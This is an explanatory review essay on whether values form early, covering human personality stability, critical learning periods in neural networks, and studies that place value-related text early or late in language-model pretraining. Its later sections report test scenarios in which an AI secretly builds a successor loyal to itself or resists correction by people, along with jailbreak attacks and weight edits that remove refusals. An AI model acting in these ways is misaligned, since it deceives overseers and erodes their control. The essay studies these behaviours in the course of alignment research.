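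Researchers have followed personality traits for longer, and in more people, than they have followed values. Roberts and DelVecchio pooled 152 longitudinal studies in 2000 and found that rank-order stability over seven years rose from about 0.3 in early childhood to 0.6 by early adulthood and 0.7 later on. At a correlation of 0.7, about a quarter of the people who start in the top half on a trait would be in the bottom half seven years later, though some of that movement is measurement error. In a larger meta-analysis in 2022, Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues found little further increase in stability after age 25.

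*Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) compares people's profiles, or which of their traits are high and which are low, across fifty years. The average correlation between a person's earlier and later profiles was 0.37. Part of this resemblance is due to most people having somewhat similar profiles. When what was typical of everyone was removed, the correlation was 0.17.

A rise in stability could mean that personality hardens as the brain matures. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa held a version of this view, arguing that traits depend on biology and change little after about 30. Others, such as Brent Roberts, argue that adults become more stable because their lives do. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, compared these explanations using 24 studies of 21,057 pairs of siblings, including twins. They split stability into two parts:

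stability = genetic share × stability of genetic influences + environmental share × stability of environmental influences

The invented figures below follow the pattern they found.

| Age | Genetic part | Environmental part | Total stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young child | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 0.30 |
| Older adult | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.68 |

With age, genetic influences become more stable but explain a smaller share of the differences between people, so their contribution to stability stays about the same. The environmental contribution rises from almost nothing to a moderate level and accounts for most of the increase in stability.

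This counts against the idea that personality stabilizes simply because genetically driven development ends. It fits the view that people settle into jobs, marriages and towns that keep rewarding the same behaviour. But environmental influences can also be stable because an earlier experience had a permanent effect. A man may be cautious at 40 and at 50 because he has the same employer, who rewards caution, or because he lost everything at 25. The method counts both as stable environmental influence, but he might change easily only in the first case, if he moved to a different employer.

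### When adults' surroundings change

The obvious way to distinguish the two is to study people whose surroundings changed sharply. Briley and Tucker-Drob cite research linking personality change to military service and to international travel, and they note that the researchers tried to rule out the possibility that people who chose these experiences were already different. In the military study, German recruits became less agreeable than comparable young men who did civilian service, and the difference remained after they went on to university or work. But recruits are usually around twenty, so this is better evidence about the formative years than about middle age.

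Measured effects on adults' moral views tend to be small. Edelmann and colleagues cite a study by Broćić and Miles of moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the person or the culture. The largest effect in the study came from a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences, which shifted people's position by only about 0.2 standard deviations compared with people who had no college degree. A shift of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Graduate school is a sustained experience, but few people enrol to have their moral views challenged.

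Migration seems a harsher test of whether adults' values are fixed, because it can change a person's neighbours, employers, newspapers and laws all at once. However, migrants have usually chosen to go and may have shared some of the new country's values before they left. Many then live and work among people from home. Researchers can't tell what the move did by comparing migrants with those who stayed behind unless they measured both groups beforehand. Even then, a migrant may spend years in the new country with little reward for thinking as the locals do.

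Vaisey and Kiley offer the best evidence that adults resist changing their opinions even when they have reason to. People often move house, change jobs and make new friends, but if these events change opinions permanently, they do so too rarely for the surveys to detect on most questions. That would be surprising if adults changed their opinions readily. But the surveys didn't record whether new friends disagreed with old ones, and people tend to replace like-minded friends with other like-minded friends. Vaisey and Kiley also warn that a settled opinion can still change permanently if circumstances do.

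Adults can change their political attitudes, as a great many did on same-sex marriage. But they seem harder to persuade than 18-year-olds, since Watergate affected young people more and political events later in life had less effect. Most adult opinions probably stay stable both because adults are less sensitive to events and because they rarely have sustained experiences that contradict their opinions. The lack of contrary experience seems to matter more for political attitudes, because people of every age changed their opinions once an issue became hard to avoid. It is unclear which matters more for basic values such as benevolence or the desire for power. Surveys show that these values shift modestly with age, but nobody has followed a large group of settled adults through years in which their surroundings consistently rewarded the opposite values.

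## Neural networks trained on poor data at the start

Researchers can't put settled adults through years of contrary experience, but they can do the equivalent with an artificial neural network. The network is made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. A network has no hormones and does not age, so if poor data at the start of training still does lasting harm, a sensitive period doesn't require a biological clock.

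### Blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, modelled their main experiment on children with cataracts. They trained networks to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. At first they blurred every image by shrinking it from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained each network on normal images for 300 more epochs (passes through the training data).

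A network never trained on blurred images misclassified about 6.4% of new images. Networks recovered if the blur ended early, but did markedly worse if it lasted more than about 60 epochs. After 140 epochs of blur, the final error rate was over 18%. In a second experiment, the blur lasted only 40 epochs and began at different points in training. It did most harm at the stage when an ordinary network improves fastest, and almost none once accuracy would have levelled off. Woodard and Pollak ask for this kind of comparison, in which the same experience happens at different ages.

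Other kinds of poor early data did less lasting harm, or none. Networks that trained on upside-down images for more than 100 epochs recovered quickly, as did networks that began with swapped class labels. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them, even though a blurred photograph carries more information than noise. A network trained on blurred images has learned, falsely, that images contain no fine detail. The researchers compare the effect of noise to the milder effects of raising animals in the dark.

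Achille and colleagues explain the damage by where the network stores information. They estimate this with Fisher information, which is roughly how much the network's outputs would change if its weights changed slightly. In normal training, Fisher information rises quickly to a peak and then falls, and sensitivity to blur peaks at about the same time. Most of the information ends up in the middle layers, which respond to details of intermediate size.

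Blurring images destroys their fine details, so a network trained on them relies more on its higher layers, which respond to the image as a whole. If the blur ends early, the network partly returns to relying on its middle layers. If it ends late, the middle layers stay underdeveloped and the first layer never learns to detect fine detail. Turning images upside down keeps their details intact, so a network trained on them doesn't need to reorganize in this way when the images are turned upright.

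### Smaller and smaller steps

The researchers called the loss of accuracy irreversible. But their networks did become harder to change on a fixed schedule, because the learning rate fell by 3% after every epoch, whether or not the images were blurred. If the blur ended late, the network was trained on normal images only once each image could change it very little.

The last column of the table shows how little the normal training amounted to. It adds up the learning rates over all of that training and converts the total into epochs at the starting rate.

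| Blur ends after | Learning rate at that point, as a share of the starting rate | Normal training, in epochs at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs | 100% | 33 |
| 20 epochs | 54% | 18 |
| 60 epochs | 16% | 5.4 |
| 100 epochs | 4.8% | 1.6 |
| 140 epochs | 1.4% | 0.5 |

By this rough measure, 300 epochs of normal images after 140 epochs of blur amounted to half an epoch at the starting rate. Such a network hardly changes despite contrary experience, like the slow learner in the invented example about confiding in friends. The falling rate also complicates the second experiment, since late blur could do little harm when the rate was too low for any images to change the network much.

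Achille and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate. The harm still appeared, though it took more epochs of blur. The decline in the learning rate therefore can't be the whole cause. However, they set the constant rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, so they didn't test the effect of large steps late in training.

### Restarting the learning rate

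Pawlak (2025) ran that test in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*. He first reproduced the damage in a similar network, with accuracies about one percentage point lower than in the original work. Resetting the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended almost closed the gap with networks trained only on clear images. Higher restart rates gave better recovery, while restarting at a rate below the normal schedule widened the gap. Pawlak concludes that repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate can largely prevent the problem.

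Starting with a small set of clear images can also reduce a network's final accuracy. When Pawlak began training with 1,000 clear images, 2% of the full set, final accuracy fell more than it did after starting with blurred images. Restarting the learning rate removed that loss completely.

Training on the same images at a high learning rate helped these networks, although more training at a tiny learning rate did not. The claim that no amount of later training helps is therefore false for them, and by Knudsen's definition they had a sensitive period. The damage was "irreversible" only under the later training that the first researchers had tried, much as the cats' damage was "permanent" only until someone injected their good eyes.

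Raising the learning rate did not quite close the gap left by blurred images, and Pawlak tested only one type of network on one set of images. When he corrupted the images of only some classes, the network kept confusing those classes with others, and raising the learning rate helped less. A high learning rate also makes larger changes to everything the network has learned, including what was worth keeping. This hardly matters for a photograph classifier, because it can relearn from the full set of clear images.

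### Why depth matters

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found related effects at a constant learning rate in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically. Each layer of a linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A stack of such layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently.

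One network had two pathways, like two eyes, and added their outputs together. The correction to each layer is multiplied by the strengths of the other layers in its pathway. If every layer of pathway A is twice as strong as the matching layer of pathway B, the same error changes A's layers four times as fast as B's when each pathway has three layers, and eight times as fast when each has four. A pathway that gets ahead therefore pulls further ahead, and once A gives the right output, no error remains to train B.

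When the researchers blocked pathway B early in training, pathway A learned everything. Blocking B late made no difference, because both pathways had already learned their share. But B could still learn after an early block. In one run, the researchers also permanently prevented A from learning one feature, and B then learned only that feature. The anatomist R. W. Guillery had seen something similar in animals with one eye closed and part of the other damaged, where the closed eye later took over only the part of the visual field affected by the damage.

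Like the boy who never asks for help, B stays undeveloped because nothing corrects it. This may explain why a deprived eye does not develop normally while the good eye is open. It fits Wiesel's monkey less well, because removing A from the model would give B a large error to learn from, yet closing the monkey's good eye hardly helped the deprived one.

The two-pathway network also gave the right output whichever pathway had done the learning, so the early block did not harm its performance. To study lasting errors, Kleinman and colleagues trained a deep linear network to fill in the missing entries of a table with 10,000 cells. It trained first on a table built from ten underlying patterns, then on one built from five. When the network was given 2,000 entries and the first stage lasted long enough, extra patterns remained in the second stage and the network filled in the missing entries badly.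 When it was given 3,000 or 4,000 entries, the early training did no lasting harm, because the extra patterns no longer fitted those entries.

### Small networks and large ones

Some networks stay impaired at a constant learning rate because they are small. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained simple image classifiers on pictures with random labels, then for four times as long on pictures with mostly correct labels. The small networks largely forgot the random labels but still ended up clearly less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels. For large networks, the order hardly mattered.

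The small networks reused many of the units that had learned the random labels, while the large ones could mostly use other units. But a quarter of the later training steps still used random labels, so this training was only partly corrective.

Harwani and Zheng report a similar effect in language models with 100 million to a billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that started with English. Both groups had the same second half, three quarters of it English, so the English-first models processed more than twice as much English overall. Like the British study of Romanian adoptees, the comparison therefore does not separate the timing of an experience from its amount. The researchers say each half was largely sufficient for the models to finish learning, but the billion-parameter models that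 started on something else had processed only about half a billion bytes of English and might well have improved with more.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, avoided this problem. Some of their models learned German or Finnish first and English second, while others alternated between the two languages from the start. Both groups got the same amount of English, and the late starters did at least as well in it as the others. Models trained on twice as much English, and no other language, did best. The late starters lost most of their first language, even when they had made eight times as many passes through the first-language data, whereas adults who emigrate usually keep theirs.

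Constantinescu and colleagues had to reduce plasticity deliberately to produce something like the human pattern. They added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the first language, and the models then kept more of that language and learned the second less well. But even in the runs without the penalty, the researchers began the second language with a new optimizer, the procedure that sets how much to change each weight. The new optimizer could have worked like Pawlak's restart and hidden a loss of plasticity.

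Training can also be more beneficial when it comes early. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares the effects of training on abstract data before, during and after ordinary language pretraining. The abstract data improved later question answering when it came first, helped less when it came in the middle, and produced no average gain when it came last, at any learning rate tested. Perhaps the model benefits from the abstract skills only if it builds on them as it learns language, in which case a higher learning rate at the end would not help.

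### A forgotten first language

People adopted from abroad as young children usually forget their birth language and learn the new one about as well as their peers. But Korean-born adults raised in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned to distinguish Korean speech sounds unusually quickly, so some trace of the language had survived. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in speech-recognition networks. They trained each network on recordings in one language until it had basic proficiency, then switched abruptly to another.

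Judging by performance alone, a network switched from German to French training soon lost its German. After 4,000 updates (changes to the weights), it predicted the next piece of a German word correctly 25.9% of the time, about the same as with scrambled audio. Its French accuracy eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French.

When these networks learned German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer updates than networks that had only ever learned French, and in 13% fewer than networks that had learned English before French. Most of the advantage therefore came from having learned German in particular, rather than from learning any earlier language. The traces of German were mainly in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process sound. Replacing those layers with ones from a French-only network reduced the advantage more than replacing higher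 layers did.

Plantinga and colleagues think low-level features persist because later learning depends on them. Changing how a network detects basic sounds would disrupt everything built on those sounds, while changing a higher layer would disrupt less. Their explanation resembles Knudsen's argument that later learning works within limits set by earlier learning, and it fits the different effects of early training on blurred and upside-down photographs.

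The researchers also left out the usual late reduction in the learning rate, so that it could not preserve traces of the early training. The rate rose for the first 12,000 updates and then stayed constant. Training on the first language lasted at most 8,400 updates, so the early steps were, if anything, smaller than the later ones. They call this fixed plasticity, though a constant learning rate doesn't guarantee that a given experience will always change a network by the same amount. The networks showed no sensitive period for learning the new language, since they learned French as well as networks never trained on German.

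### Experience as the default explanation

Plantinga and colleagues propose treating the effects of experience alone as the null hypothesis, the explanation researchers assume until evidence counts against it. Anyone who claims that a biological window closed would have to show an effect larger than ordinary learning would produce. A lasting trace of early experience would not be enough, because their networks had one without ageing.

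That is a sensible default for research on children from institutions, where people have often inferred a sensitive period from the lasting effects of deprivation, but it is hard to apply. To show that an effect is larger than learning would produce, researchers need to know how large an effect learning produces. In these experiments, that varied with the network's size, depth and learning rate, and nobody knows which settings would correspond to a child.

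Much about sensitive periods would still need a biological explanation. People generally learn a second language less well if they start after childhood, and the text models didn't show this until researchers reduced their plasticity. Researchers have also found molecules that limit plasticity in the visual cortex. Plantinga and colleagues accept that biology may add to the effects of experience, but their networks can't show how much because they do not mature.

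These networks all learned to recognize images, fill in tables or process language, and none of the experiments measured a value. Swapping the class labels may come closest to changing a value, since the network has to respond differently to things it can already tell apart, and networks recovered from that easily. If a value is mostly how a system responds to what it recognizes, later training might change it just as easily. But if the system's other habits come to depend on the value, the value could be as hard to change as the features in the lowest layers.

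## Value-related text placed early or late in language-model pretraining

The text used to pretrain language models includes a great deal about how people and machines ought to behave. Researchers can move some of it earlier or later in pretraining and test what the finished model does. Three studies published in 2026 did this, and a fourth traced when models first represent character traits such as malice. These studies bear more directly on values than the experiments on images and speech, although they mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or which of a few listed actions it picks.

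### Safety data from the start, the middle or never

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of their safety data consisted of harmful web pages that another model had rewritten. Some rewrites kept the facts but explained why acting on them would be dangerous. Others were short conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request. For one set of models, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text, so that these models learned to predict the tag whenever a passage was turning harmful.

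Three models began receiving safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%, and a fourth never received any. Before the safety data was added, the models trained on text without the harmful pages. The experiment therefore compares teaching models about harm early with keeping them ignorant of it at first, and none of the models started with harmful text.

The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests at three stages: after pretraining, after ordinary instruction tuning that included some refusals, and after fine-tuning on school maths problems. The maths stage is relevant because earlier research had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They also attacked the models with strings of characters optimized to make them comply.

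They generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling draws each new token from the ten most likely. A safety-guided search called SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations going and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the warning tag.

| Test | Safest starting point, ordinary sampling | Safest starting point, safety-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
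| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | 20% (0% also did well) | 0% |
| Optimized attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the model that never received safety data was the least safe after pretraining, so keeping a model from learning about harm apparently does not teach it to avoid harm.

The good results for the earliest start come from the search, which depends on how well the model predicts the warning tag. A model that has seen the tag from the beginning has had more training in predicting it. Sam and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell safe from harmful text more easily from the internal activity of models that started early, especially those trained with tags. An early start thus made the models better at recognizing harm, which helps the search. Ordinary sampling is a better test of what a model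 tends to do without the search, and there a somewhat later start usually did best.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general facts before it can properly absorb lessons about safety, and that lessons given too early may produce only shallow rules. They did not test this. They also do not report repeating the pretraining, which took about a week per model on 32 powerful processors, so some of the differences between starting points could be due to chance.

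Models that started receiving safety data earlier also received more of it. A model that started 60% of the way through pretraining received it for only the remaining 40%. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of data, so the amount can't fully explain the differences between models. But all three models that received safety data were still receiving it when pretraining ended. To find out whether the effects of early safety data last, the researchers would have needed a model that received it during only the first 40% of pretraining.

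### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model behaves worse after training on text about AI systems that behave badly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. They then trained the models on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a final stage of pretraining with better text and a refreshed learning rate.

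The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text, including its discussion of AI. For a second model, they used a blocklist to remove most of that discussion. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as mock news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

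The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The figures show how often each model picked the misaligned action, meaning the one that went against what people wanted from it.

| Text in pretraining | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
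|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

For each question in the first column, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar scenarios, so a model could do well on those questions without learning anything general. The fall from 40% to 6% on the other questions is better evidence of general learning. But a model could do well on both sets with a rule as simple as "an AI assistant takes the responsible-sounding option". The ordinary model's 45% is also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have had no strong leaning for the stories to overcome.

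All four models then went through the same post-training: two passes through 2.15 million example conversations, then preference optimization on 270,000 pairs of answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Most of the gap remained after post-training, as it fell from 36 points (measured without that instruction) to 25.

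That gap may have survived post-training because few of the safety examples dealt with deception or power-seeking by the AI itself, the behaviors the questions tested. Most concerned users asking for dangerous or abusive material. The gap's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that these tendencies are hard to change.

The stories about badly behaved AI are more informative, because post-training removed their effect when they were included throughout pretraining. The model trained this way ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues think that a model with a clear idea of misbehaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added the stories only near the end of pretraining, the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training. If early training had the most lasting effect, the results should have been the opposite.

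Good stories also worked when they came late. In one version, the researchers added them only after midtraining, in the last 1% of training before post-training. After post-training, this model picked the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for a model trained on such stories throughout. The late-story model was trained on only about a tenth as much of the synthetic text. Before post-training, late stories changed the answers more than stories spread over the whole run. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so the two-point difference is too small to show an advantage for either.

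### A persona from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, using a better-controlled comparison. They began with a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and the use of power. They then used another model to insert a short first-person reflection into each of about a tenth of the pretraining documents, some harmful and some benign. In each reflection, the model evaluated the preceding text against the constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only about 0.55% to the training text.

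The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The early model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, the late model only in midtraining, and a third model in both. Two comparison models never trained on them. The early and late models trained on the same reflections and the same other text, so the amount of value-related text can't explain a difference between them. All five then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, in which an assistant answered in the same reflective voice.

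The model with early reflections chose the right action 66.7% of the time on a four-option test of the constitution, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. Late reflections made little difference. On two-option dilemmas that the training had not covered, the early model chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the late one.

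The early models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others put learning and creativity first. The early models' ranking was closer to the constitution's, but with only 16 values to rank, the agreement was not significantly better than chance.

Early reflections had no such advantage against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals; late ones protected the model at least as well. In an exception among the dilemmas, the ordinary model did best where the risky action was to resist correction by people. A model with more firmly held values might be more likely to resist changes to them, but one category of one test is weak evidence for this.

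### An advantage that appears in post-training

Most of the early model's advantage appeared after pretraining. At the end of pretraining, it scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points at that stage and grew to 18.2 points only after fine-tuning.

The kind of fine-tuning mattered too. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on the same user prompts with their original answers instead of answers in the reflective voice, the early model showed no special advantage on the dilemmas. Fine-tuning has to connect the assistant to the character in the pretraining text, a step they call "persona binding".

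This looks more like early learning that made a later lesson easier than like a value that formed early and resisted change. Knudsen's owls could use an unusual sound map as adults if they had learned it when young, and the speech networks relearned German faster than they could have learned it from scratch. One of the persona experiments shows such a carry-over directly. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then checked whether the finished assistant still cited it. The early model did so at 21% of its usual rate on average, and the ordinary model never did. A model can cite an article on honesty without being honest, but the early model must have kept something from pretraining to cite it at all.

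Minder and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Fine-tuning in the reflective voice improved every model on all three kinds of test, including the models pretrained without any reflections. It improved the early model more, but the fine-tuning was a single pass through 300,000 short conversations, so the results don't show what longer or different post-training could do.

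The advantage may also depend on scale. The researchers first trained smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. On the constitution test, the early model scored 37%, the late one 28% and the ordinary one 26% (guessing would give 25%). On the dilemmas, the early model was only 2.2 points better than the ordinary one. Minder and colleagues interpret the larger gap at 3 billion parameters as a sign that early training matters more as models grow. That is possible, but the larger models were also trained on five times as much text, and with only two model sizes and one training run at each, the trend could easily be due to chance.

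### When traits first appear inside a model

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of OLMo-3, an openly released 7-billion-parameter model whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

To find the vector for a trait, the researchers gave the model a description of a character called Alex, for example malicious in one version and kind in another, and had it continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They recorded the model's internal activity as it wrote and averaged it separately for each version. Subtracting the kind average from the malicious one gives a direction, or persona vector, that separates malicious writing from kind writing. Adding this vector to the model's activity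 while it writes should make the text more malicious. Another model scored the resulting text from 0 to 100.

OLMo-3 had usable directions by 0.22% of the way through pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. Among the traits, malice was at full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

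Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added the early directions to the activity of the post-trained model, and the directions still pushed its writing towards the same traits. Preference optimization weakened the effect on malice and sycophancy but did not remove it. The results were mostly similar in Apertus, another open model, whose earliest saved copy came 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But directions for evil taken at most points in Apertus's pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

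The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones 0. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions would almost always score much closer to 0, so the early and final directions are related. The representation could still have changed a lot.

### Why a lasting representation is not a lasting value

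A persona vector shows that the model can tell malicious writing from kind writing and can produce either, but not which it tends to produce. OLMo-3 already had this direction at the end of pretraining, but it hardly affected what the model wrote. Without the vector added, the model's continuations averaged 1.5 out of 100 for evil on the standard test, and adding it raised the score by about 11 points.

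Models seem able to learn about harmful behavior without adopting it, much as an actor can play a poisoner for decades without wanting to poison anyone. They may even need that knowledge to recognize harm. In the experiment with safety data, models that could better separate harmful text from safe text were easier to steer away from harm. The model trained on the most text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned after post-training than one trained only on ordinary text.

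Moskvoretskii and colleagues summarize their findings as "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". But the strength of a value is most of what matters about it. Two people may understand equally well what it would mean to betray a friend, and differ only in how much the idea attracts or repels them. If post-training can weaken a trait until it rarely affects a choice, the value has changed even if its representation remains. That representation may make the trait easier to bring back, which is a good reason to monitor it.

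### Separating dose from timing

The three experiments on text placement have conflicting results about whether placing text early is better, partly because they held different things constant.

| Study | Largest model | Value-related text in the late version, compared with the earliest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | About 40% (start at 60%) | Depends on how the model generates answers |
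| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 10% | Nearly equal after post-training |
| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion | The same | Early better on choices, late at least as good against jailbreaks |

Only the persona experiment matched the dose, so it is the best evidence for an effect of timing. But the late model also learned its reflections at a lower learning rate. The rate stayed at its peak for most of pretraining, then fell steadily to zero in the closing stage. It averaged about 94% of the peak over the whole run and 50% over the late model's midtraining. The blurred-image networks had a similar problem, and most of their apparent critical period disappeared when Pawlak raised the rate again.

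The late model's midtraining was entirely about producing reflections, while for the early model they were a tiny part of every training step. That concentration should have helped the late model, which complicates the comparison. This experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more. The researchers could find out by repeating the late version with the learning rate held at its peak.

Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate again for midtraining, and late text worked well in their experiment. This fits the idea that a falling rate explains some of the disagreement, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The two studies also differed in almost everything else. One used stories about AI systems in general, while the other used remarks in the voice of a particular character, and their questions and post-training were different too.

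### Choices on paper

These studies tested values in only a narrow range of situations. Multiple-choice answers from small models are also hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues found that their models picked the first option about 95% of the time when asked to answer a constitution question with a letter. To correct for this, they showed every question four times with the options in different positions and added up the log probabilities the model gave to each option's letter. The correction is sensible, but the resulting answer may reflect a preference that is weak compared with the model's bias toward the first option.

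The researchers also had to filter the dilemmas. A stronger model checked the labels that marked some actions as risky and judged only 43% of them clearly correct, so the researchers kept only the dilemmas whose labels passed. They relied on probabilities partly because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. Tice and colleagues likewise describe their questions as simplistic and note that their models could not handle long tasks with tools. A model that picks the honest option in a test question might act differently during a real task if dishonesty would help it finish.

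All the models are also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The larger persona models did not behave like the smaller ones, so there is little reason to assume either result would hold in a system hundreds of times their size.

### Later training that did not push back

After post-training, Minder and colleagues trained their models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. All the models got worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, but those with early reflections kept their lead. Refusals were more fragile. The share of plainly worded harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and introducing reflections early gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training brought the share back to about 2%.

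The researchers also edited the models' weights to remove the internal direction the models used to refuse requests. Refusals fell sharply, but the models with early reflections still gave the best answers on the constitution test and the dilemmas. So whatever early training contributed to those answers did not depend on that direction.

This is evidence that some effects of early text last. It is weak evidence that later reinforcement could not change them, because training on chemistry lessons and maths problems doesn't reward dishonesty or cruelty, so it can weaken a value only by accident.

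Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave much more widely. Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI would prevent this, and report that it did not, even though their models' good answers had survived training that was mostly unrelated to them.

None of the three experiments on the placement of text included reinforcement learning. OLMo-3 did undergo reinforcement learning, which changed its expression of the four traits only slightly, but that training rewarded answers that could be checked for correctness and had little to do with malice or flattery. Minder and colleagues note that AI companies already use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and they don't know whether their persona would persist through it. To find out whether values learned early are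 harder to change, researchers would have to reward the early and late models equally for acting against the constitution, then compare how much training it took to change each model's behavior.

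## Changing a language model's values after pretraining

Post-training gives developers a chance to change the values a model learned in pretraining. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' stances on contested topics at intervals throughout post-training to find out when they changed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances substantially, and the preference optimization that followed usually changed them much less. Either supervised fine-tuning had fixed the models' values, or preference optimization provided little training signal to change them.

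### Stances during fine-tuning

The researchers used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. A model answered each question five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

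Researchers trained one of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion parameters, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. The model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When they instead trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15 and the probability of a neutral one did not rise. Each model moved towards the most common stance in its training examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

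Nobody designed either dataset to teach a view about immigration. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tends to avoid taking sides, so a model trained on them may have learned a way of answering rather than a value. The study shows a large change in what the model says, which is weaker evidence of a change in how it would act.

### Preference pairs that disagree

For the next stage, Bhatia and colleagues compared three methods of preference optimization. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) does too, but it stops widening the gap between the two answers once it reaches a set margin.

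After training on two popular preference datasets, stances mostly stayed near where fine-tuning had left them. The researchers suspected that the datasets were responsible, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed in things like length and tone. They therefore built new pairs of answers for 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer on immigration changed.

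| Method | Ordinary preference data | Disagreeing pairs, supportive answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

DPO could evidently have changed the model all along, but the ordinary data contained too little disagreement to do so. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because PPO and SimPO moved the model no further with disagreeing pairs than with ordinary ones. Not all the shifts with ordinary data were small, either. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, compared with 0.38 from fine-tuning.

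Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developer sets the weight of this penalty, β. For a model with only two possible answers, the ideal result of such training is

new odds of the preferred answer = old odds × e^(reward difference / β)

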